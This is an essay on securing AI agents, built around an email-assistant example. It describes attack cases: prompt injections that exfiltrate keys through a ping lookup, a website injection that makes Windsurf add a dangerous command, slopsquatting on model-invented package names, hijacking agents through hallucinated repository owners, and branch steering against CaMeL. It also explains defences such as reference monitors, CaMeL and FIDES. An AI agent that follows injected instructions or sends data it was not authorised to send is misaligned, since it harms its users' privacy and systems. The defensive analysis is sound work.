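| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instruction | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The efficiency prompt described an executive assistant mainly concerned with avoiding delays. Few developers would recognise that as a security decision, and many would think it described the product well. The choice of prompt could affect a single model much more than it affected the average. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, let through under 1% of the phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another.

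Litvak then tried more specific instructions, including one that told the model to check whether the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @) matched the link's domain. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. A developer could easily have released the product at that point.

But an attacker can register a domain and use it for both the sender's address and the link. The test set contained 73 such emails, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of them. In most of the successful attacks where a model gave an explanation, it cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was genuine. The rule also failed on legitimate emails with links to other sites, such as a shared document or a video meeting. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of the 100 that Litvak tested. The rule had looked effective because the domains matched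 in 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the main test.

Specific instructions also made some models catch less phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of it with the general prompts but 75.4% with a narrow one. Litvak treats this as a loss, but with the general prompts Haiku had also blocked 81.2% of the legitimate mail, so part of its earlier success came from blocking most mail, legitimate or not.

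The exact percentages may not apply to a current product. Litvak tested only fast, cheap models, newer models may be less sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and real mail is more varied than synthetic mail. But the domain rule would be a mistake with any model that followed it, because the attacker controls the evidence the rule uses.

### Why careful developers make mistakes too

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the "human weak link" among its security principles. A user may approve a permission request without understanding it. An administrator may write a policy that permits too much, which violates least privilege. A developer may introduce a bug into the reference monitor, which violates complete mediation. The paper argues that a good design must account for all three failures. Developer misuse covers the administrator's and the developer's mistakes but not the user's,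 although developers often rely on the user's approval as the last safeguard.

The paper examines eleven attacks and attributes only two to the human weak link, which looks too low. One of the other nine was an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but mistakenly let the agent run `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable, without approval. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file for the agent to read secret keys and include them in the name of the computer to check. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server. Anthropic made this mistake even though it presumably knows more about the risks of agents than most companies that build on its models.

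Developers make mistakes partly because they specify an agent's behaviour in natural language. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is ambiguous because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. The clinic's letter can properly go to the user's own doctor but not to a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with Android, where app developers choose from a fixed set of permissions for an app with a fixed purpose. An agent's task can change during a conversation, so its developer doesn't know in advance which permissions it will need, and the easiest option is to grant a lot of them.

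Ordinary testing does little to correct excess permissions. A missing permission makes a test fail, so the developer adds it, but an unnecessary one causes no failure. A developer who checks whether an assistant writes good summaries won't notice that it can also send mail. Tests with malicious input are better, but can easily miss a rare failure. If 2% of injections succeed, independently of one another, a developer who tries 20 has about a 67% chance of seeing none succeed.

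The safe configuration is also often the less useful one. Litvak's security-first prompt stopped the most phishing, but it also blocked more than half of legitimate mail, and few people would keep an assistant that did that. Requests for approval also make a product less convenient, because they interrupt the user. The Model Context Protocol's official guidance, *Security Best Practices*, lists common mistakes with OAuth permissions, including "bundling unrelated privileges to preempt future prompts". A developer who does this makes the product more pleasant to use but gives more access to anyone who steals the token.

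The same guidance shows how one developer's shortcut can become another's default. It warns server developers against advertising every possible permission. But when a server doesn't specify which permissions it needs, the guidance tells the application to request everything the server advertises and leaves the decision to the sign-in service and the user. So if the server's developer has ignored the warning, the user, who is probably the person least able to judge the request, may be asked to approve a long list of permissions.

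Finally, the technology changes faster than developers can learn it. A major revision of MCP came out on July 28, 2026. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, which found that the revision removes some old weaknesses and makes OAuth mandatory but leaves more for developers to secure. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, makes much the same point from experience of building agents. (Padilla's measurements are from July, so they can't show whether mandatory OAuth has helped.)

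MCP no longer keeps track of sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart gives the application an identifier, which the application sends back with each later request. The server's developer now has to check that the identifier belongs to the person who sent it. If the developer forgets, anyone who guesses or obtains another user's identifier can open that user's cart. The official guidance explains this clearly, but developers may not read it.

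### Whose fault is a dangerous default?

In April 2026 a dispute began over who should prevent one such mistake. It concerned stdio, the mode in which MCP starts servers on the same machine as the application. The application starts the server by running a command from its configuration. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* quotes a complaint from OX Security, a company that sells security products, that if the command doesn't start a working server, the application receives an error, but only after the command has run.

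This is safe enough while only the machine's owner can write the command. OX looked for products that let someone else write it. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the research began with GPT Researcher, which let users supply the command for a server of their own. Any operating-system command they entered would run on the computer hosting the product. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, describes a different weakness in Windsurf, a programming tool. A malicious website could inject an instruction that led the model to add a dangerous command to the configuration file. Windsurf then ran the command without asking the developer.

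OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* says that the company ran commands on six live platforms and that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable. This is an upper estimate because an attack works only where outside input can reach the command.

Anthropic told OX, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX adds, in its own paraphrase, that Anthropic called the design a secure default and considered developers responsible for cleaning up the input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* also warns that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once someone starts it. Whoever deploys a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. The official MCP guidance adds that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable", and that an application with one-click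 installation must show users the full command and get their approval. According to bdtechtalks, the vendors also wanted flexibility, on the view that a universal standard should put few limits on what developers can build.

OX answered that "developers are not security engineers", and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to each find and fix the same flaw. It wanted Anthropic to change the official software kits so that they would run only commands on an approved list or declared in advance in a manifest. Every product built on the kits would then inherit the protection.

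Anthropic's reply makes sense for a programmer who reads and approves a command on her own screen. It doesn't work for GPT Researcher, where the user who supplies the command may be the attacker, or for Windsurf, where nobody approved anything. But OX exaggerates what its own remedy would achieve. It claims that a single change would instantly protect every downstream product, yet one of the affected products it lists, Upsonic, already had a list of approved programs. OX got past it by passing arguments to those programs.

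The two sides also disagree about what kind of assumption to make. "Developers will check their input" is a favourable assumption. OX found ten products where it was false, and marks only three of them as patched. Making developers responsible in a vendor's policy doesn't make them more careful. Critics of cryptographic libraries have long said the same about interfaces that programmers keep misusing.

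The critics therefore seem right that a predictable mistake is a design flaw, at least when a safer default would cause developers little inconvenience. It is less clear how much inconvenience it would cause here. A program that starts other programs has to run some commands, and a strict list of allowed commands would get in the way of developers with unusual but legitimate needs. A possible compromise is a strict default that developers can deliberately switch off. Some would do so carelessly, but probably fewer than now overlook the danger.

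### Developers who intend harm

A developer who wants an assistant to steal mail can switch off any safe default, so someone outside the system he builds has to defend against deliberate misuse.

A company that sells access to a model can forbid certain uses in its usage policy, check who its customers are before offering them risky capabilities, monitor traffic for signs of abuse, and close the accounts of abusers. These measures have little effect on people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, because they don't need an account with the company.

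The registries that distribute tools can also check what they publish, but OX planted a trial malicious server in nine of the eleven MCP registries it tried, which suggests that many don't check well. For a developer who installs such a tool, the tool's author is another attacker, and its descriptions and results are adversarial input.

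## Why make all three assumptions at once?

There are three arguments for covering hallucination, adversarial input and developer misuse in a single threat model, and each has limits. A company could instead treat them as separate problems, with one team making the model more accurate, another looking for injections, and a third reviewing code and permissions.

### One check can cover every cause

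When the email assistant asks to forward the clinic's letter to a stranger, the request looks the same whether the model invented the address or took it from a malicious email. A reference monitor that forbids mail to outsiders blocks the request in both cases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies on this kind of enforcement and aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause".

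Making all three assumptions at once means nobody has to predict which failure will occur, or work out in a fraction of a second which one has just occurred. *Insecure / Unreliable Model Output*, an entry in a threat catalogue from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, similarly groups convincing misinformation and malicious code under one threat. The first control it lists is to inspect and validate the model's output before passing it to users, applications or plugins.

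But the check works only if the policy can recognise a bad action from the request. Suppose the user wants the assistant to answer her mail, so the policy lets it reply to anyone who has written to her. If the model hallucinates and confirms a dentist's appointment for the wrong day, the monitor will let the reply through, because the policy allows replies to the dentist. The check will probably stop a smaller share of injections than of hallucinations, because an attacker who knows the policy can look for a harmful action that it permits, while a hallucination would produce one only by chance.

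The monitor can block an action without identifying its cause, but developers need to know the cause to fix the problem. If the model hallucinated, they might try a better model or give it the missing information. If it followed an injection, they should look for the same email in other mailboxes. A record of what the model had read is worth keeping because it can help them tell which happened.

### Triggers and permissions

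Harm requires both a harmful request from the model and permission to carry it out, as the case of the clinic's letter showed. If the two are independent, the chance of harm is the chance of a harmful request, times the chance that the system permits it, times the chance that nobody stops it.

Separate threat models can hide how these failures combine. The team responsible for accuracy may accept an occasional invented email address because it assumes the assistant only reads mail. The team that connects the tools may leave the send function in place because it assumes the model is reliable. Probably neither team has written down its assumption about the other's work. A joint threat model requires somebody to compare these assumptions.

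An attack doesn't always depend on a developer's mistake, though. An assistant that answers mail needs permission to send it, and an injection can exploit that permission even though the developer granted it for good reason. The failures also influence each other. Litvak's phishing tests showed that a developer's choice of system prompt can make the model easier to deceive.

### Defences that fit only one cause

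An injection filter scans what the model reads for hostile text. If the model invents the family doctor's address while summarising harmless mail, the filter misses the error because the mail contains no hostile text. The unauthorised messages in OpenAI's office-software test were probably errors of this kind, since the test's difficulty came from ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources.

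Defences against hallucination have the opposite weakness. Suppose a developer adds a rule that the assistant may only write to addresses that appear in the user's mail. This would catch the doctor's address that the assistant invented, but the attacker's address would pass because the attacker put it in the email. FINOS's entry also recommends that systems cite their sources. Citations help readers spot unsupported claims, but an assistant can accurately cite a malicious document for a false claim.

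Neither kind of defence helps if the developer forgets to apply it to the calendar tool.

The argument that one check covers every cause applies to the monitor, which examines the resulting action, and not to the filter, which examines the input for signs of one particular cause. A designer who worried only about injection might install a filter and stop there, but one who also expects ordinary model errors has a reason to limit the model's actions first. The filter is still worth having because it reduces the number of harmful requests the monitor has to catch.

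### Distrusting the model does not protect the policy

Hallucination and injection are both failures of the model, so a designer can cover both by assuming the model may do anything. Computer scientists call this kind of failure a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). A Byzantine component may stop, give wrong answers, or give different answers to different parts of the system.

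"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes several generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. Three generals cannot be sure of agreeing if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. Without unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total, so tolerating one traitor takes at least four generals.

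*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes much the same assumption about the model. It even treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, which must withstand any request the model sends, as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

The remedy is different, however. Lamport, Shostak and Pease relied on having enough sound components to outvote the faulty ones. A designer could run several models and let them vote, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models from four companies to write code and looked for invented names of packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers install. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a vote could easily approve one of them. These were under 5% of the distinct invented names but made up about 42% of all mentions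 of invented names.

Agent designs therefore tend to rely on a reference monitor, and their security depends on the monitor and its policy being correct. Developer misuse damages both. In the `ping` attack on Claude Code, for example, the permission system followed its rules, but one rule was wrong. The equivalent for the generals would be a mistake in the procedure that all the loyal ones follow, which recruiting more loyal generals would not fix.

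The designer also can't distrust the developers as completely as the model. If every trusted part could be wrong in any way at the same time, a security argument would have no basis. The threat model must therefore assume only that developers will make some mistakes in some places. Keeping the trusted computing base small makes those mistakes easier to find. But as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges, even perfect enforcement doesn't show that the policy expresses what people wanted.

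This division between an untrusted model and trusted rules no longer holds if a second language model writes the policy or acts as the monitor, because hallucination and injection can then affect the trusted side too. For example, one malicious email might compromise both the assistant and the model monitoring the assistant.

### The email assistant in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the failures combine. Suppose a company's email assistant handles 10,000 tasks a day across many installations.

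- In 1 task in 10,000, the model hallucinates a harmful message and tries to send it. This gives 1 bad proposal a day.
- 1 task in 1,000 includes an email with an injection, which works 5% of the time. This gives another 0.5 a day.
- 20% of installations can send mail, because their developers left an unnecessary send function connected.
- Users review messages before they go out, but miss 20% of the harmful ones.

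If these are independent, the number of harmful messages sent is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.06 a day, or about 22 a year. The table shows the results of changing one or two of the numbers.

| Change | Harmful messages a year (approximate) |
|---|---|
| No change | 22 |
| Half as many hallucinations | 15 |
| Half as many installations can send | 11 |
| Injections work 60% of the time | 102 |
| Attackers target only installations that can send | 51 |
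| Injections work 60% of the time and attackers target only installations that can send | 450 |

Halving the number of installations that can send does more good than halving hallucination, because it also reduces the harm from injections. It is probably easier too, since it only requires changing settings. Halving hallucination is possible in some areas, but not every method works. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that retrieval, which adds looked-up information to the prompt, cut the average share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Three of the other six methods produced a higher average than using no defence.

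The figure of 22 depends on injections arriving at random installations, but real attackers choose their targets. If they only attack installations that can send, the 20% factor no longer applies and injections do five times as much harm. If injections also work 60% of the time, they cause about 438 harmful messages a year, while hallucinations still cause about 15. A 60% success rate is far above the rates in published tests of the best current models, but well below what Nasr and colleagues achieved against most of the defences they attacked.

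Targeting also changes which remedy works. Suppose the company again halves the number of installations that can send, and the attackers direct the same number of emails at the rest. The total falls only from about 450 to about 445, although the same measure did the most to reduce random failures. Removing the send function everywhere would bring the total to zero. Better review still helps. If users miss 10% of harmful messages instead of 20%, the total halves, at least until attackers learn to write messages that users approve.

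### Package names that models invent

Hallucination, attackers and careless developers can all contribute to an attack when models invent package names. Programmers usually install packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where almost anyone can upload one. If a model writes code that needs a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code. The next developer who gets the same suggestion and installs the package without checking runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

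The main study is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the original task required. They then checked every name against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

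Of 2.23 million package names generated by the models, 19.7% did not exist. These included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%.

An attacker needs an invented name that the model will suggest again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Many of these errors are therefore repeatable, which makes them more useful to an attacker than random errors.

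Checking that a package exists before installing it catches an invented package name only until an attacker registers that name. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider the check ineffective against slopsquatting. A list of well-known packages would work better, but somebody has to maintain it. They also retrained two models on examples without invented names. The rate of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama 7B. Their scores on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3% for DeepSeek Coder and from 19.6% to 16.4% for CodeLlama.

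The study measured what the models wrote and assumed that users would install the suggested packages without enough checking. Its models dated from 2023 and 2024, but Churilov reused its prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The comparison is rough because Churilov counted only install commands and import statements and didn't ask the models follow-up questions. The newer models may also have seen the prompts in training. Still, the best of them did only about as well as the best one in 2024, which is surprising given how much models have improved at programming since. An agent that looks packages up in the registry might do much better, but Churilov did not test any.

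Attackers seem to have made little use of the opportunity so far. According to Churilov, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. The purpose of most of the others is unknown, since security researchers also reserve names to keep them from attackers. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware until the registries removed it.

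The clearest case from 2026 had no attacker. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces it to October 2025, when a public project added 47 agent instruction files written by a language model. Two of them told agents to run a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name seems to blend the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the files, apparently without checking them, and the name spread to 237 code repositories.

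In January 2026 Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, registered the name with an empty package. After an initial burst of downloads, which Eriksen attributes to automatic scanners, the package got one to four a day. Eriksen believes these came from agents following the instructions, although download counts don't show whether an agent or a person downloaded the package. The downloads were harmless only because a researcher registered the name before an attacker did.

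The August npm campaign certainly involved an attacker, but the role of hallucination is unproven. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that the campaign uploaded more than 700 malicious packages in 48 hours. Despite its title, the article says only that the package names "appear" to be either AI-invented or random. The Hacker News (2026) quotes an OpenSourceMalware researcher who is equally cautious. Neither article reports that a model ever recommended one of the packages.

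In ordinary slopsquatting, the attacker's code harms the developer's computer directly. The model doesn't have to read the code, so it isn't adversarial input in the strict sense. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a version that does include adversarial input. A user asks an agent to download a software project by name and leaves out the owner, as people usually do. The model fills in a wrong owner. If an attacker controls that address, the agent downloads text containing an injection and may carry out the injected instructions through its terminal, which runs commands on the computer.

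The attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials with programming assistants, and in 40% to 100% with general personal assistants. For example, the programming assistant Cursor fetched the planted project in 7 of 20 trials and ran the attacker's commands in 5 of those 7, a success rate of 25%. Each test had only 10 or 20 trials, so the percentages are imprecise. Spira and colleagues ran the attack as a demonstration and warned the companies before publishing.

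It's less clear here that a developer made a mistake, because a programming assistant needs a terminal to do its job. The weak point is arguably that the agent could run commands from newly downloaded text without anyone's approval, which OWASP would call excessive autonomy.

### Is this too pessimistic?

A critic could object that these failures rarely happen together, and that a designer who prepares for all of them will put a lot of resources into a system that does less. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that controls outside the model can require engineering work and make a system slower and less useful.

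Engineers do reject pessimistic assumptions when they require too many resources. Many systems that keep copies of data on several computers assume that a faulty computer simply stops and never sends false answers. Three computers are then enough to tolerate one failure, whereas tolerating a Byzantine fault, in which a computer may send false answers, would require four. The simpler assumption is sensible in a company's own data centre, where nobody is likely to be trying to make the computers send false answers, but much less so for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

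Making the joint assumption also means accepting only that each failure can happen and that they can happen together, not that they often will. A designer can still put more effort into the more likely or more harmful failures, and does not have to impose every restriction at once. If the monitor works correctly, a narrower policy still blocks everything the old one blocked, so the designer can start with the least burdensome restrictions and add others later.

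Some of those restrictions barely inconvenience users. In the worked example, the send function served no purpose, so nobody would miss it. Restrictions are more of a burden when users want the assistant to send mail. Suppose, with the same invented rates, that the 20% of installations need the send function, and that their users spend five seconds reviewing each of 1,000 legitimate messages a day. That takes about 500 hours a year. If attackers choose targets at random and succeed 5% of the time, review stops about 88 harmful messages a year, which works out to nearly six hours of review for each one. Some companies would reasonably decide that this isn't worth the time. If attackers target these installations and succeed 60% of the time, review stops about 1,800 harmful messages a year, at about 17 minutes each.

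So the objection is strongest where attackers have little interest or the model can do little damage. An assistant that only shows its user news summaries, in a program that can't load outside images or links, hardly needs a joint threat model. The low number of registered package names suggests that attackers may be less active than researchers fear, at least in this area. But that could change quickly, because registering a name is free and Churilov estimates that a search for invented names on a similar scale would cost only about $1,160.

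## What design requirements follow?

A developer who assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong still has to decide what must remain true when the model is wrong (the objective), what the system must do to keep it true (the requirement), and how to check whether it does (the test). The table gives all three for the email assistant. Most of the requirements come from OWASP's entry on excessive agency, with information-flow control and output validation added.

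| Assumption | Objective | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may request any action, and the developer may connect more than the task needs | Harmful requests fail for lack of permission | Least privilege: a mail tool that can only read, and a login that permits only reading | Remove each function and permission in turn, and leave it out if the assistant still does its job |
| The model may use any route to the outside, and the developer may forget one | No action escapes the policy | Complete mediation: every tool call passes through the reference monitor | Try to reach an outside address through every tool, including the calendar |
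| The model may ignore its system prompt, and the monitor may have a bug | The mail service itself refuses what this user may not do | Authorisation in the downstream system: the service checks each request against the user's own rights | Use the assistant's login to ask for another user's mail |
| Hostile text may steer the model, and the model may confuse private with public data | Private data reaches only people entitled to it | Information-flow control: labels on data, and a check before it leaves | Put a unique marker in a private letter and look for it in everything that leaves the system |
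| The output may be false or malicious | No other software acts on unchecked output | Output validation: fixed formats, and no outside links or images | Submit malformed output and disguised links |
| The model may choose a harmful action that the policy allows | Nothing irreversible happens on the model's decision alone | Approval: the user confirms each message before it goes out | Mix harmful test messages with real ones and count how many users approve |
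| Some failures will get past every check | People notice the harm and can trace its cause | Logging and monitoring (**limits damage only**) | Stage an incident and reconstruct it from the log |
| A failure may repeat faster than people can react | One failure does not become thousands | Rate limits (**limits damage only**) | Try to send 1,000 messages at once |

OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they don't prevent excessive agency. A limit of 20 messages an hour would not have kept the clinic's letter private, because one message is enough to expose it. But if the assistant had started sending the letter to everyone in the address book, the limit would have given somebody time to notice.

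The test for least privilege takes permissions away one at a time because ordinary tests don't reveal the unnecessary ones.

The assistant's own reference monitor has to check whether the user wanted an action, because authorisation in the downstream system doesn't establish this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The mail service can block access to another user's mailbox, for example, but it has no way to check whether the user wanted a particular letter forwarded.

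### The email assistant, rebuilt

OWASP offers three remedies for its mailbox example: a mail tool without a send function, a login that permits only reading, and a rule that the user must press "send" herself. The rebuilt assistant uses the first two. It also displays its summaries as plain text, so they cannot load outside images.

If the model again invents an address for the family doctor and tries to forward the clinic's letter, the request fails because the assistant has no send function. The assistant may still give the wrong day for the dentist's appointment, because restricting its permissions doesn't prevent false statements. A button that opens the original message would at least make the summary easy to check.

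If the model instead obeys the stranger's email, it can't send the letter or hide it in the address of an image. The stranger can still corrupt the summary, for instance by getting the model to write that the clinic wants the user to call a certain number. The user might then give her details to the stranger over the phone.

The developer might later swap the ready-made mail tool back in, with its send function. The login only permits reading, so the tool still couldn't send anything unless he made a mistake with the login as well. But if he saves the summaries in a public folder, the test results leak as before. To prevent that, calls to the storage tool must also pass through the monitor, and the policy must forbid saving to public folders.

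This design is enough for an assistant that summarises. An assistant that answers mail also needs permission to send, and the monitor has to distinguish good messages from bad ones. For that, the monitor needs a record of where the address and the text came from, which CaMeL and FIDES track.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends its design. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the task and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. FIDES uses the same pattern. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context.

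Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. CaMeL would proceed like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
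3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the channel's messages to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function. The function looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

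If an attacker has posted a message in the channel telling the agent to forward Bob's files, the message may influence the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address. The injection can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything read the channel. The attacker can still change the address. A policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients would block the attacker's address, but it would also block the genuine one, because both come from the same channel.

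CaMeL does not protect the plan in every case. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policy checks, two injections succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model had written a loop that carried out whatever the file said. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer as a person would, and describes an attack called branch steering. For example, if a plan says to forward urgent letters and file the rest, an attacker can get a letter forwarded by making it look urgent. Computer-use agents are more exposed to this attack because their plans contain about ten times as many branches as plans for ordinary tools.

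*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt. If a user pastes a stranger's text into that prompt, the privileged model will therefore read it.

CaMeL offers less protection against a hallucinated plan. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send her test results to her doctor, and the privileged model makes up the address and writes it into the program. Nikolaou and colleagues' version treats values written directly into the program as trusted, because they didn't come from outside text. A policy that checks only whether the recipient is trusted would allow the results to be sent. To catch the error, the policy would have to require that the address come from the user's request or her contacts.

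CaMeLoT can catch some mistaken plans before they run. It turns the program into a map of every path the program could take, and a model checker (software that searches such maps exhaustively) tests each path against rules about the order of events. One rule for an agent that handles security alerts is:

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host, isolation))

The agent may never disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path through the program breaks this rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for this agent, deliberately choosing rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The result therefore shows that the method works, but not how often models write such plans.

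The interpreter enforces the developer's policy even if it is wrong. The attacker still can't normally add steps to the plan, but can do a lot of harm by changing the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with its checks off, and none succeeded with them on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of false instructions. CaMeL without policies roughly halved their success rate, and its normal policies lowered it only slightly further. Its strict mode, which also tracks how data influences the choice of branch, blocked all the attacks. The paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

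### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) present FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, where they set out to show which tasks an agent can complete under strict rules about data. The FIDES planner chooses one action at a time, so it can react to what it learns, while CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance.

Every piece of data has a label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). When FIDES combines data, it combines the labels cautiously. Anything derived partly from an untrusted source is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

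{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose the user asks the assistant to check her three newest emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add it to her calendar.

1. The mail tool returns the emails, labelled untrusted. The planner has seen only trusted text so far, so FIDES stores the emails in variables and shows the planner just the variables' names.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
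3. The planner looks at the answer. It comes from untrusted text, but a single yes or no can hardly contain an instruction, so the developer may write a policy that accepts it.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the participants in a fixed format and stores them in another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. FIDES checks the policy before it makes the call.

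Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the call. The second permits data to be sent only to people who are allowed to read it. With the second policy alone, an injection could still make the assistant send a message, but not one that reveals private data to an outsider. A developer can also set finer rules, such as requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

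The formal guarantee for confidentiality is called explicit secrecy. Take two mailboxes that have the same public contents and different private ones. If the agent carries out the same sequence of tool calls on both, the public contents must still be the same afterwards. In symbols, for mailboxes d₁ and d₂ and a sequence of steps g:

if d₁ and d₂ agree on public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on public data

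This guarantee does not cover the agent's reasons for choosing those steps. If the agent books a cancer specialist only after reading a certain test result, anyone who can see the booking can guess the result. A stronger guarantee would prevent such leaks, but it would forbid almost every public action after the agent had read anything private. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, and most developers would probably agree.

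The labels can stop some hallucinations as well as attacks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his unread mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has emailed to ask about the figures, which he isn't entitled to see yet. The agent might tell Marco even without an injection. FIDES would label the reply {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent couldn't send it to Marco on its own.

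Other mistaken plans get through. In one test task, the user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, but FIDES had hidden the descriptions in variables because they were untrusted. Without requesting the descriptions, the planner classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, because untrusted text had not influenced the decision, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Labels record where information came from, so they can't be used to detect when a conclusion drawn from trusted information is a guess.

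FIDES cannot detect wrong policies or wrong labels. It also assumes that the system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not protect against poisoned tool descriptions.

Microsoft has started to turn the design into products. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, also has experimental support, but only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. That server labels everything from a private repository as trusted. This is convenient, but a hostile message that a colleague copied into a private repository would be labelled trusted too.

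### What the defences cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. Costa and colleagues measured task success without attacks and counted successful injections separately. The table gives their results with GPT-4o.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
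|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but that Costa and colleagues, after reading them, judged harmless or wrongly scored.

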